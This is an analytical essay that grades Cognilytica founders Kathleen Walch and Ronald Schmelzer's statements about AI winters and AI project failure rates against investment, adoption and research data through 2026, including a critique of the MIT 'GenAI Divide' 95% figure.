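# Cognilytica on AI winters and the limits of AI adoption: the record scored

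## Who Walch and Schmelzer are, and what they said about AI winters

Kathleen Walch and Ronald Schmelzer are technology analysts who founded Cognilytica, an AI research and training firm, in 2017. They told businesses that most AI projects fail, and they repeatedly asked whether the field was heading for another "AI winter", a period of years when AI funding, interest and research all fall after disappointed expectations. They first asked this in 2017, five years before ChatGPT brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content) into mass use. The years up to December 2026 provide a good deal of evidence for checking their claims.

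### The firm and its product

The two hosted a weekly podcast, AI Today, and wrote columns for Forbes and the trade publisher TechTarget. Schmelzer had written for TechTarget since 2017 and for Forbes since 2018, according to his career profile on The Org.

Cognilytica's main product was Cognitive Project Management for AI (CPMAI), a method for running AI projects, with a paid certification. Schmelzer explained it in a January 2022 webinar, and TechTarget published the transcript as *Piloting machine learning projects through harsh headwinds*. CPMAI is based on CRISP-DM, an older procedure for data-mining projects, and keeps its sequence of steps: understand the business problem, understand the data, prepare the data, build the model, evaluate it, and put it into regular use. Cognilytica added some AI-specific requirements and two-week work cycles like those in agile software development.

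The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body for project managers, bought Cognilytica in September 2024. In its announcement, *Project Management Institute Leading the Transformation of the Project Management Profession* (2024), PMI promised that CPMAI would join its certifications and that both founders would join its team. PMI's podcast page *How to Avoid AI Project Failure* lists Walch as director of AI engagement and community and Schmelzer as director of AI partnerships and outreach. Schmelzer has since founded Scalebrate, a platform for very small businesses, according to his TechTarget contributor page, *Ron Schmelzer*.

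Walch and Schmelzer warned that AI projects fail, and they openly sold a course, CPMAI, that was supposed to prevent those failures. In the webinar, Walch told listeners not to "buy vendor snake oil", and a little later Schmelzer recommended CPMAI. *Why Most AI Projects Fail* (Schmelzer and Walch, 2024) opens with a failure rate of 70–80%, lists ten mistakes, the ninth of which is believing vendors, and closes with advice to get certified.

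Cognilytica's commercial interest doesn't make its claims false, but its failure figures need support from someone who gains nothing from a high number. A high failure rate is good for a business that sells a way to prevent failure, but a real AI winter would be terrible for it, because companies that have stopped starting AI projects don't pay to certify the people who run them. If anything, Cognilytica had an incentive to warn of a winter that good practice could still avert, which is close to what Walch and Schmelzer did.

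### What counts as a winter

In 1984, when money was pouring into AI, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case to the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Within five years, the big government programmes would collapse, every startup would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, recounts this in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in the magazine Communications of the ACM.

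Later definitions differ over how much has to go wrong. Haughn's trade glossary entry, *AI winter*, defines it as a quiet period in research and development that begins when vendors fall short of their promises and customers stop buying. Fortune (2025) describes it as a stage in past hype cycles when enthusiasm waned. The AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) gives the most concrete list in *Implications for AI Research*: research money dries up, companies shut down their pilots (small trials of an AI system before deciding whether to use it in regular work), funding proposals avoid the word AI, and articles appear about why the technology failed.

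In May 2022, Walch and Schmelzer named declines in investment, interest and research as three signs of an AI winter. A full winter requires all three at once, for years. The first of the two famous winters may not meet that standard.

### The 1970s and weak computers

Walch gave her history of the winters in a Forbes column, which the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI Winter Coming?* summarises in a few undated paragraphs. In that summary, the first wave of AI ran from about 1956 to the early 1970s and stopped because computers were too weak for researchers' ambitions. The second came in the 1980s, when companies used cheap desktop machines to build expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying rules. It stopped because these programs needed a lot of data and storage cost too much. By this account, storage is now cheap and computing power abundant, so the remaining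 worry is promising too much.

The claim about computing power is partly right, since early AI did depend on large and expensive machines. But in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an earlier column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes an obstacle that better machines would not have removed. When AI researchers applied the new theory of computational complexity to their own test problems, they found that the key ones were "NP-complete" or worse. In practice, the work their general methods had to do could grow explosively with the size of the problem. For example, a planning program that must search every combination of n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ combinations to search, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Hardware was a limit, but researchers reached it so early because of their methods. Senator similarly concludes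 that logic could not scale to real-world problems or represent their richness.

AI funding also changed for reasons that had little to do with computers. The Lighthill report of 1973 is usually blamed for the cuts. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned it from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. According to Haigh, the council wanted it specifically to justify withdrawing funds from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and research on how the brain functions, but he opposed funding a new science of machine intelligence that would unite the two.

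In the same year, the US Congress, worried that the military had too much power over university research, barred the Pentagon's research agency ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world, so such a restriction would hurt AI labs regardless of how fast their computers were.

Haigh goes further and denies there was any winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the decade.

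Membership lists measure interest rather than funding, and Haigh grants that the famous labs that depended on ARPA contracts may well have suffered. But interest is one of the three things that must fall for a period to count as an AI winter, and it was rising fast. Senator keeps the conventional dates, from the mid-1970s to 1980, but gives no figures to counter Haigh's. Walch's count of two winters is the standard one, but there was probably only one.

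### The 1980s and costly storage

Nobody seriously disputes the second winter, but the explanation for it is a problem because expert systems did not need much data. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them against test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the specialist for a correction. The best-known commercial example, XCON, turned customers' orders for the computer maker DEC into manufacturing configurations, and its first release had 480 rules, which need little storage. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote the approach, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a high-functioning professional.

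Companies that bought expert systems to automate expertise found that they had to hire new experts to maintain them. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Haigh argues that few companies could sustain that, particularly when a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

Senator adds that the systems could not learn and were brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. They also tended to automate a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed disease did not help doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of what doctors do.

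Falling hardware prices even contributed to the downturn, which is close to the opposite of the storage explanation. Several firms sold specialised workstations for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, and cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them.

Storage does belong in this history, but in the rise of statistical language processing. In the 1970s and 1980s, a group at IBM built statistical speech recognition trained on 100 million words, largely from transcripts of the company's antitrust defence. By 1984 its system could transcribe a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Statistical methods displaced hand-written rules in language processing only around 1992, as processors and storage were rapidly getting cheaper. Haigh recounts this in *Between the Booms*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, and notes that IBM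 did not regard the work as AI.

Expensive hardware thus helps explain why the replacement for expert systems took so long to arrive, but not why expert systems failed. In the Dukakis summary, either Walch or her summariser seems to have read the needs of modern machine learning back into the 1980s, but it is impossible to tell which.

The winter was severe but patchy. Investors stopped funding AI startups, research grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Yet Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses, and the new methods that later took over the field, including neural networks, developed in those years. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A decline in research could mean less money, fewer people or fewer ideas,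 and in the 1990s these did not move together.

### Overpromising

By December 2024, Schmelzer and Walch no longer included hardware in their explanation. They called overpromising and underdelivering "the primary problem that has led to prior AI winters". They use "overpromising" to mean claiming more for AI than it can deliver at the time. An undated episode description for AI Today's *AI Failure Series* makes the same point, that the field keeps repeating the mistakes that led to two winters.

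This is a much better explanation than storage. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, said that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". In the 1980s the Pentagon promised Congress that its Strategic Computing Initiative would have direct military applications, including a self-driving land vehicle, but it abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. McDermott's 1984 warning is the most useful evidence because he gave it during the boom. He spoke of "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster, and by the end of the decade much of his scenario was under way. Senator draws the same lesson from the episode and lists it first: AI researchers should be careful about their claims.

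The word "primary" is harder to defend. Computer people overpromised about nearly everything, and Haigh observes that reality eventually exceeded the era's over-optimistic predictions about graphics, databases and computer communication. His comparison of expert systems with relational databases, the kind that Oracle sells, is awkward for Walch and Schmelzer. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both moved from university labs into startups at about the same time. Only expert systems collapsed, because companies could not build the skills to use them effectively. Hype made that collapse worse, but it would not have happened if the product had not failed.

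Blaming AI winters on excessive expectations is also nearly circular if a winter is defined as what follows disappointed expectations. The claim is informative only when someone says beforehand which promises are excessive, as McDermott did with the self-driving vehicle.

### What they said, and when

The earliest entry is the fifth episode of the AI Today podcast, *The AI Winters*. Its page has no date, but the podcast was weekly and the AI Today listings date episode 4 to 27 September 2017 and episode 6 to 11 October, so it probably came out around 4 October. In the description, Walch and Schmelzer ask whether the third wave of AI will end in a "new renaissance" or another winter, whether the field is still overpromising, and whether it depends too much on single sources of funding. They give no answer. The week before, in AI Today's *Guest Expert* (2017), the guest, author James Barrat,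 explained why he thought there would be no further winter.

A boom can also end without a renaissance or a winter, so the absence of a renaissance would not prove a winter. Senator lists three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, which brings a winter; "realism", in which the bubble deflates slowly and the technology becomes one tool among others; and "explosion", in which the technology meets its expectations and transforms the world.

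Later episodes follow the pattern of the first. The research organisation CNA interviewed both hosts for its own podcast, AI with AI (2021), whose feed dates the interview 31 December 2021. CNA's *AI Today, Tomorrow, & Forever* lists AI winters among the topics without reporting what the hosts said. The three signs come from AI Today's *Is the next AI Winter approaching?*, of 19 May 2022, whose description also gives no answer. AI Today's *AI Glossary Series* (2022) offered a definition in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, and a 2024 episode was about whether the mood was turning against AI.

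Schmelzer took firmer positions in his TechTarget columns. In August 2020, he wrote in *Machine learning limitations marked by data demands* that machine learning was "clearly here to stay", but that it was too early to judge how widely organisations would adopt it. Six months later, he discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in *Artificial general intelligence examples remain out of reach*. He had "no doubt" that many decades of research lay ahead, but added that "we just don't know". He also wrote that normal conversation was out of reach for the systems of the day, which remained true for another 21 months.

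| Date | Source | What the authors said or asked |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 October 2017 | AI Today, episode 5 | Renaissance or another winter? No answer in the description |
| 19 August 2020 | TechTarget, Schmelzer | Machine learning is here to stay; too early to judge adoption |
| 1 February 2021 | TechTarget, Schmelzer | Many decades of AGI research lie ahead |
| 31 December 2021 (feed date) | AI with AI, both | AI winters among the topics; no position in the description |
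| 27 January 2022 | TechTarget, both | Machine learning pilots stall; beware of vendors' hype |
| 19 May 2022 | AI Today | Is a winter approaching? Names the three signs |
| 9 December 2022 | AI Today | Defines an AI winter |
| 2024 | Podcast episode | Is the mood turning against AI? |
| 12 December 2024 | Schmelzer and Walch | Overpromising was the primary problem behind past winters; 70–80% of AI projects fail |
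| November 2025 | Signed article | Taken up later |

The grades in the later sections are based on descriptions of podcast episodes and on signed articles, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The recordings were not used, so an answer that Walch or Schmelzer gave on air does not affect the grades if the description omits it. The grades are also not based on the Forbes columns, which were not read in the original. Walch's column on AI winters is represented only by the Dukakis summary, and the others are not used.

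Each claim gets one of four grades. A claim is right if events up to December 2026 confirm it as worded, and wrong if they contradict it. It is partly right if one part holds and another fails, or if it holds only under one reasonable definition of its terms. It is too vague to score if nothing that happened could have contradicted it, which includes any question its authors left open. Based on its description, the 2017 episode is too vague to score.

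## The May 2022 question: was another AI winter approaching?

On 19 May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, Walch and Schmelzer devoted a 42-minute episode of AI Today to whether another AI winter was approaching. In its description they named "3 main reasons for a winter": declines in investment, interest and research. The three declines work better as signs of a winter than as reasons for one, because a fall in investment is part of what a winter is and does little to explain it.

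### The slump of 2022

The question was fair and well timed. PitchBook, which tracks venture capital, found that AI startups raised $48.2 billion in the first half of 2022, 20.9% less than a year earlier, according to *Tough Economy Hits AI Startups* (2022), an article in the newsletter The Batch. They raised only $20.2 billion of that in the second quarter, 27.8% less than in the first. The episode came out in the middle of the second quarter, months before the press reported that quarter's figures.

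Second-quarter AI funding was 44% lower than a year before, while venture funding as a whole fell 25%, according to Tech Brew's *The VC slowdown is happening faster for AI startups* (2022). Crowdfund Insider's *VC Activity in AI and Machine Learning Declines Significantly in Q2* (2022) reported that only 21 of the 70 AI product categories PitchBook tracked were on course to attract more venture money that year. Exits, the sales and share offerings through which investors get their money back, fell from $144.2 billion in the first half of 2021 to $27 billion.

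Rising inflation and interest rates could explain the decline without an AI winter, since investors tend to avoid risky companies when borrowing is expensive. The decline was also measured against 2021, an extraordinary year, and AI funding was still on course to beat its 2020 total of $65.3 billion. PitchBook itself rejected the word "winter" and expected AI investment to rise from around $175 billion in 2022 to over $350 billion in 2025.

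Two years earlier, researchers had worried about the technology more than the money. In the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* (January 2020), Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau", and the roboticist Noel Sharkey said he liked the term "AI autumn". Neil Lawrence of Cambridge disagreed and thought the field was still in its "wonder years". Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said that recent advances had come from more data and computing power and that this approach would not scale for every problem. He may still be right, but more data and computing power took the field from there to ChatGPT in under three years. The BBC interviewed individual researchers rather than polling the field, and none of them gave a probability.

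### Investment: two bad years, then a record

The best annual figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its private investment series counts funding for AI companies from venture capital and similar sources. Its corporate investment series adds acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

Nvidia's sales are a useful second measure because its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and its sales figures are available up to October 2026. Morningstar's *Nvidia earnings predictably outstanding results; strong forward guidance* gives revenue of $18.1 billion for the quarter to October 2023, up 206% from a year earlier, which implies about $5.9 billion for the quarter to October 2022. The figures for the next two years come from AlphaStreet's *NVDA Earnings*, and the last figure comes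 from Nvidia's results of 17 November 2026.

| Year | Corporate AI investment ($bn) | Private AI investment ($bn) | Nvidia revenue, quarter to October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | not used |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | about 5.9 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | 18.1 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | 35.1 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 57.0 |
| 2026 | no full year yet | no full year yet | 115.8 |

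Corporate investment fell 44% between 2021 and 2023, so anyone who took the May 2022 episode as a warning about funding had some evidence for a year and a half. More than half of that fall came from acquisitions, which dropped from $175.4 billion to $82.3 billion. The price of an acquisition goes to the company's previous owners and doesn't pay for any AI work. Private investment, which does fund AI work, fell by 28%.

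Both series then recovered fully, more than doubling in 2025. PitchBook's forecast that investment would double between 2022 and 2025 was, if anything, too low. Over those three years, Stanford HAI's figure for corporate investment grew 2.3 times and its figure for private investment grew three times. PitchBook measures investment differently, so only the growth rates are comparable.

Data center construction also grew, but without the dip. The biggest cloud companies have more than doubled their yearly capital spending since ChatGPT's release, and Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. AI data centers can now draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand.

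Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. In late 2023, Morningstar had projected that it might reach $100 billion for all of Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year.

Two days after those results, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, far more than all the world's AI startups raised in the first half of 2022. It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion only five months earlier, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

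The investment sign is partly right as a warning. Investment fell for two years, but the decline ended well short of an AI winter.

### Interest: up, whatever people think of it

ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In the United States, the share of adults using it rose from 48% to 56% between 2025 and early 2026.

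These adoption levels are somewhat uncertain because they depend heavily on who counts as a user. Stanford HAI's comparison of countries puts American adoption at 28.3%, half the other figure. It is much clearer that adoption is rising. Developer activity is rising too. Uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, have tripled since 2023.

To measure how much people value generative AI, economists asked American users how much money they would want for giving it up entirely for a month. The median answer more than tripled, from $3.40 in 2025 to $11.40 in early 2026, and the average rose from $98 to $125. A minority of users therefore value these tools highly, but half would give them up for a month for $11.40 or less, which suggests that some of the interest is shallow enough to fade.

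None of this measures approval. Polls show that many Americans view AI negatively, and in 2024 Walch and Schmelzer discussed the subject in an AI Today Podcast episode, *Is the Mood Turning Against AI?* But a souring mood doesn't reliably predict a fall in use. One researcher told the BBC in 2020 that the public's view of AI was "increasingly dark", and the biggest surge of users in the field's history came afterwards. For interest to decline, people would have to stop using AI or paying for it, and they haven't. A warning in 2022 that such a decline was about to begin would therefore be wrong.

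### Research: more papers, fewer notable models

Researchers published about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, though growth in 2024 was a modest 6.3%. Attendance at the main AI conferences, which fell for more than a decade after 1986, reached 101,000 in 2025.

One series that did fall was the research group Epoch AI's yearly count of notable models. It rose from 78 in 2021 to 91 in 2022 and 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. The decline doesn't mean much, because Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand and keep adding older ones. The 2025 count is also still above that of 2022, when Walch and Schmelzer asked their question.

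The bigger change is in who does the research and how much of it they share. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities made one on their own. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Companies' contributions to each year's 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. A growing part of AI research therefore never reaches a journal, so the paper counts probably understate the total.

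Those counts stop in 2024, but the figures for conference attendance and notable models run to 2025, and neither shows a decline in research. A 2022 warning that research was about to decline would also have been wrong.

### Why the question itself has no score

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)². Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in May 2022 three people had forecast an AI winter by the end of 2026. None came, so o = 0:

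- A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.1² = 0.01.
- One who said 50% scores 0.25.
- One who said 80% scores 0.64.

The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is q but announces p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when they announce what they believe.

By the standard used for the 2017 episode, Walch and Schmelzer's May 2022 question is too vague to score. They gave no probability, so the formula has no p. They also set no deadline, so o could never become 0, since the winter could always arrive next year.

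It was possible to do better at the time. In 2018 Anthony, a question writer on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked its users to predict the value of an "AI winter index" at the end of 2021. Seventy-nine people made forecasts, and the site settled the question in February 2022, three months before the podcast episode.

Erich Grunewald's *The prospect of an AI winter* (March 2023) is an even better model. He gave a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, and defined a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. His forecast will score 0.0025 if no winter comes by then and 0.9025 if one does.

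The result under his definition also depends heavily on the threshold. Corporate investment fell 44% between 2021 and 2023, which came close to meeting it. If the threshold had been a 40% fall from the 2021 peak, 2023 would have counted as an "AI winter" even though excitement over ChatGPT was at its height, and a sensible forecast of 10% would have scored 0.81. This supports Walch and Schmelzer's approach of looking at three signs, because investment alone nearly gave a false alarm that the other two signs would have corrected.

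### The cold snap of 2025

Talk of a winter returned in autumn 2025. Sharon Goldman reported in Fortune (*We're not in an 'AI winter'*, 2025) that customers were questioning their returns, investors were looking harder at small and midsize startups, and the cost of computing was keeping competitors out. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) traced the change of mood to disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 and to an MIT study of companies' returns on AI. The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund then warned that an AI bubble might burst.

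Goldman's sources disagreed about what they were seeing. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, thought companies were correcting inflated expectations without pulling back, saying, "Our thermometer was broken before." Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG called the moment "early spring".

Hall was closer to right about where AI investment was heading, and the cold snap description was wrong. Seven weeks later, Nvidia reported a 62% rise in revenue, as described in Goldman's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts trillions in AI infrastructure spending* (2025). Within another year, its revenue had doubled. IBM's podcast episode *Google Antitrust, Anthropic's USD 183B leap* had covered the "AI winter" talk alongside a funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. About 14 months after that round, the company's stock market value was more than nine times as high.

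The bubble warnings are harder to dismiss because they were a different claim. Spending falls in a winter but rises during a bubble, when prices have run ahead of what the assets will earn. So Nvidia's record sales count against a winter in 2025 or 2026, but they can't show that its customers will earn the money back. Investors evidently hadn't settled the matter by November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* mentions continuing worries about a bubble, and unease over the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, on the day of the largest share offering ever.

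### A winter may still come

Walch and Schmelzer could fairly reply that they asked a question rather than making a prediction, and that the story isn't over. Because they predicted nothing, they can't be graded "wrong", but if a winter arrives in 2029, they also can't claim credit for having raised the subject in 2017, twice in 2022 and in several other years. A firm answer would also have needed a date. The machine learning consultant Eric Siegel told a podcast run by the software firm Agiledrop that "AI winter is definitely coming", but he didn't say when, so nothing can prove him wrong.

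Forecasts are more useful when they include a mechanism. William Eden, whose case for a winter Grunewald summarised in 2023, argued that AI was too unreliable to be very profitable and that the world would get at most another hundredfold increase in computing power. At the growth rate that Stanford HAI measured, a hundredfold increase takes a little under four years, so the world should be reaching Eden's limit about now. Nvidia's sales show no sign of that limit. Eden's claim about profit may prove more accurate, because AI companies' computing bills have grown very fast along with their revenue.

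In a 2017 episode of AI Today, the two hosts worried that AI depended on too few sources of money, and that worry has proved well founded. In 2025 the United States accounted for 83% of the world's private AI investment, and California for three-quarters of the American total. Twenty-eight funding rounds that year exceeded $1 billion. An AI winter could now begin if a fairly small number of investors changed their minds, whereas in the 1980s it took a general loss of confidence.

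A forecaster quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter* says the largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3–5 million, and that costs rose about 300-fold in the next five years. Another rise of that size would mean a single run costing $500 billion in 2030, which even the biggest technology companies couldn't afford. So the forecaster expects "a bit of an AI winter", or at the very least slower progress, unless AI has transformed the economy by the end of the decade. Slower progress would be much milder than a winter, because investment could level off at its present height without any of the three signs turning negative.

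## The claim that most AI projects fail

Investment can keep rising while most of the projects it funds fail. Two signed articles, one by Schmelzer and Walch and one by Walch alone, give a figure for how many fail.

### Two lists of mistakes

In December 2024, Schmelzer and Walch said that 70–80% of AI projects fail, but they gave no source, period or definition of failure. Eleven months later, in the Fortune commentary *Why your AI projects keep failing*, Walch (2025) relied on an MIT report when she wrote that 95% of companies' AI initiatives were failing to deliver a measurable effect on profit and loss.

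Walch's article lists seven mistakes, which overlap a good deal with the earlier ten.

| Group | December 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Treating AI as ordinary coding; too little data; poor data | Poor or insufficient data |
| Goals | No clear business problem or return | Unclear business goal |
| Trials unlike real use | Sheltered proofs of concept; training data unlike real data | Testing only in lab conditions |
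| Cost | Underestimating time and money | The same |
| Upkeep | No plan to maintain the model | The same |
| Overpromising | Believing vendors; expecting too much | Expecting AI to solve everything |
| Management | Not listed | Poor project management |

The emphasis changed between the two lists. Four of the first six mistakes in the 2024 list were about data. In the 2025 list, when Walch was working for the Project Management Institute (PMI), data quality was sixth out of seven, and a new entry, poor project management, was second.

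### Where the 70–80% might come from

Two figures of about this size were already in circulation, and neither was a measured project failure rate.

RAND, an American research institute, is usually credited with the claim that as many as 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other technology projects. But according to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, RAND was citing other people's research. For its own study, *The Root Causes of Failure* (2024), RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. Interviews like these can identify causes, but they can't measure how often projects fail. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* adds that most of the engineers weren't managers, which matters because engineers may be quick to blame managers. RAND qualified the 80% figure with "by some estimates", but by July 2025 Fraunhofer USA was repeating it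 as fact and citing RAND.

The second figure comes from the research firm Gartner (2018), which predicted in February 2018 that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. A project can do that without failing. For example, a fraud detector can save a bank a lot of money even if it wrongly flags some customers. Even a perfectly accurate detector can be cancelled because nobody uses it.

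Eight months later, Gartner announced that about 70% of 307 digital commerce organisations called their AI projects very or extremely successful. The respondents helped set their companies' digital commerce strategy, so some were presumably judging their own work. Still, a writer citing Gartner in 2018 could have used either figure.

### The MIT report and the 95%

The 95% figure can be traced to *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which published preliminary findings from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI initiatives.

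They then estimated how many organisations had got how far with two kinds of generative AI:

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes per 100 that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80 |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25 |

The 95% includes every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row. Most of those organisations never piloted a custom tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made this objection in early 2026 and concluded that about a quarter of the organisations that piloted such tools succeeded. The report's summary partly caused the confusion by variously applying the 5% to organisations, to pilots and to tools that reached production.

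The bar for success was also high. A custom tool counted only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and states that the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. Challapally and colleagues concede that six months may be too short for complex systems. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor quoted at length in Raynovich's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), pointed out that missing this bar "explicitly does not mean 'zero returns'", but the report's summary attributes zero return to 95% of organisations.

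The sample is also small. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks likely, it represents about three organisations. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, three successes out of 52 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 16%.

Wiblin's last objection is about motive. The people behind the report work on AI agents, and they concluded that companies need AI agents, naming NANDA among the solutions. The report therefore calls for the same caution as Cognilytica's own figures.

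Estrada (2025) reported in *MIT report*, a Fortune article, that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing, and the news contributed to a fall in technology shares. Walch repeated the figure in Fortune three months later, after Werbach and Raynovich had published their criticisms. She also wrote that fewer than 20% of enterprise systems got beyond the pilot stage, but in the report 20% is the share that reached that stage.

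The corrected arithmetic gives a failure rate of 75% among organisations that piloted custom tools, which is in the middle of Schmelzer and Walch's older range. This does not confirm their range, because the figure comes from about ten organisations and the same calculation for general chatbots gives a failure rate of only 20%.

Two weeks before Walch's column, a Wharton report found that 75% of enterprises already had positive returns on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compared the two headlines. Both could be true, since a company can lose money on most of its pilots and still earn a positive return overall.

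### One hundred pilots

Suppose a company runs 100 pilots. Forty go into regular use, 25 of those meet the company's original goal, and five of those 25 measurably raise profit within six months. These invented numbers illustrate a real problem.

| Definition of success | Successes | Project failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reached regular use | 40 | 60% |
| Met its goal | 25 | 75% |
| Raised profit within six months | 5 | 95% |

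The same 100 pilots produce all three failure rates. The last rate would rise to 98% if the company had chosen those pilots from 300 ideas and someone used all 300 as the denominator.

A programme with a high failure rate can still be a good investment. If the company's 100 pilots cost $50,000 each and the 25 that met their goal eventually return $400,000 each, it spends $5 million and gets back $10 million. Some of the 60 abandoned pilots were useful too, because one reason to run a pilot is to find out cheaply whether an idea works.

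The 70–80% figure is too vague to score without a definition of failure. The 95% figure is wrong as a project failure rate, because the report behind it doesn't show that 95% of projects or pilots failed.

### Did failure hold back adoption?

Walch began her 2025 column by saying that "virtually every organization is trying its hand at AI" but very few see the payoff. This implies that companies can start using AI easily enough but then get stuck. Official surveys can test whether nearly every organization is trying AI.

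| Businesses surveyed | Earlier share using AI | Later share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in producing goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (late 2025) |
| United States, in any business function | 17.3% (mid-November 2025) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |
| United Kingdom, 10 or more employees | about 12% (September 2023) | about 35% (June 2026) |
| European Union, 10 or more employees | 13.5% (2024) | 20.0% (2025) |

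Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) gives the older American series, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the newer one. The British figures are from the Office for National Statistics, and the European ones are Eurostat's, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

The two American rows are separate because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so the jump from 10% to 17% isn't growth. The question changed again in October 2026, when an executive order made the bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. Willison (2026) wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* whether this would affect the answers, but it made no obvious difference in the next two surveys.

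Walch greatly overstated how many organisations were trying AI. When her column appeared, fewer than one in five American businesses reported using it. She may have had large companies in mind, where use is much more common. By Willison's averages, about 30% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in February 2026, and 40.7% did by October. A year earlier, a chart of the old series had seemed to show big companies cutting back, which people took as a sign that the boom was fading.

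Other counts are higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, though the data apparently come from customers of the payments firm Ramp, who aren't representative of businesses in general.

Adoption can rise even when most AI projects fail. If three-quarters of pilots fail, a company that runs five independent ones has a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75⁵), and one is enough for it to count as a user. Companies that don't use AI mostly give reasons other than project failure. The most common barrier in UK government research was having no identified need for AI, at 71%, according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). Eurostat's list is missing expertise, legal uncertainty and worries about data privacy, according to Euronews (2026).

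Businesses also became better at predicting their own AI use, so overpromising seems to have declined, at least among buyers. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, reported by TechInformed, compared what firms expected with what they did six months later. In late 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were.

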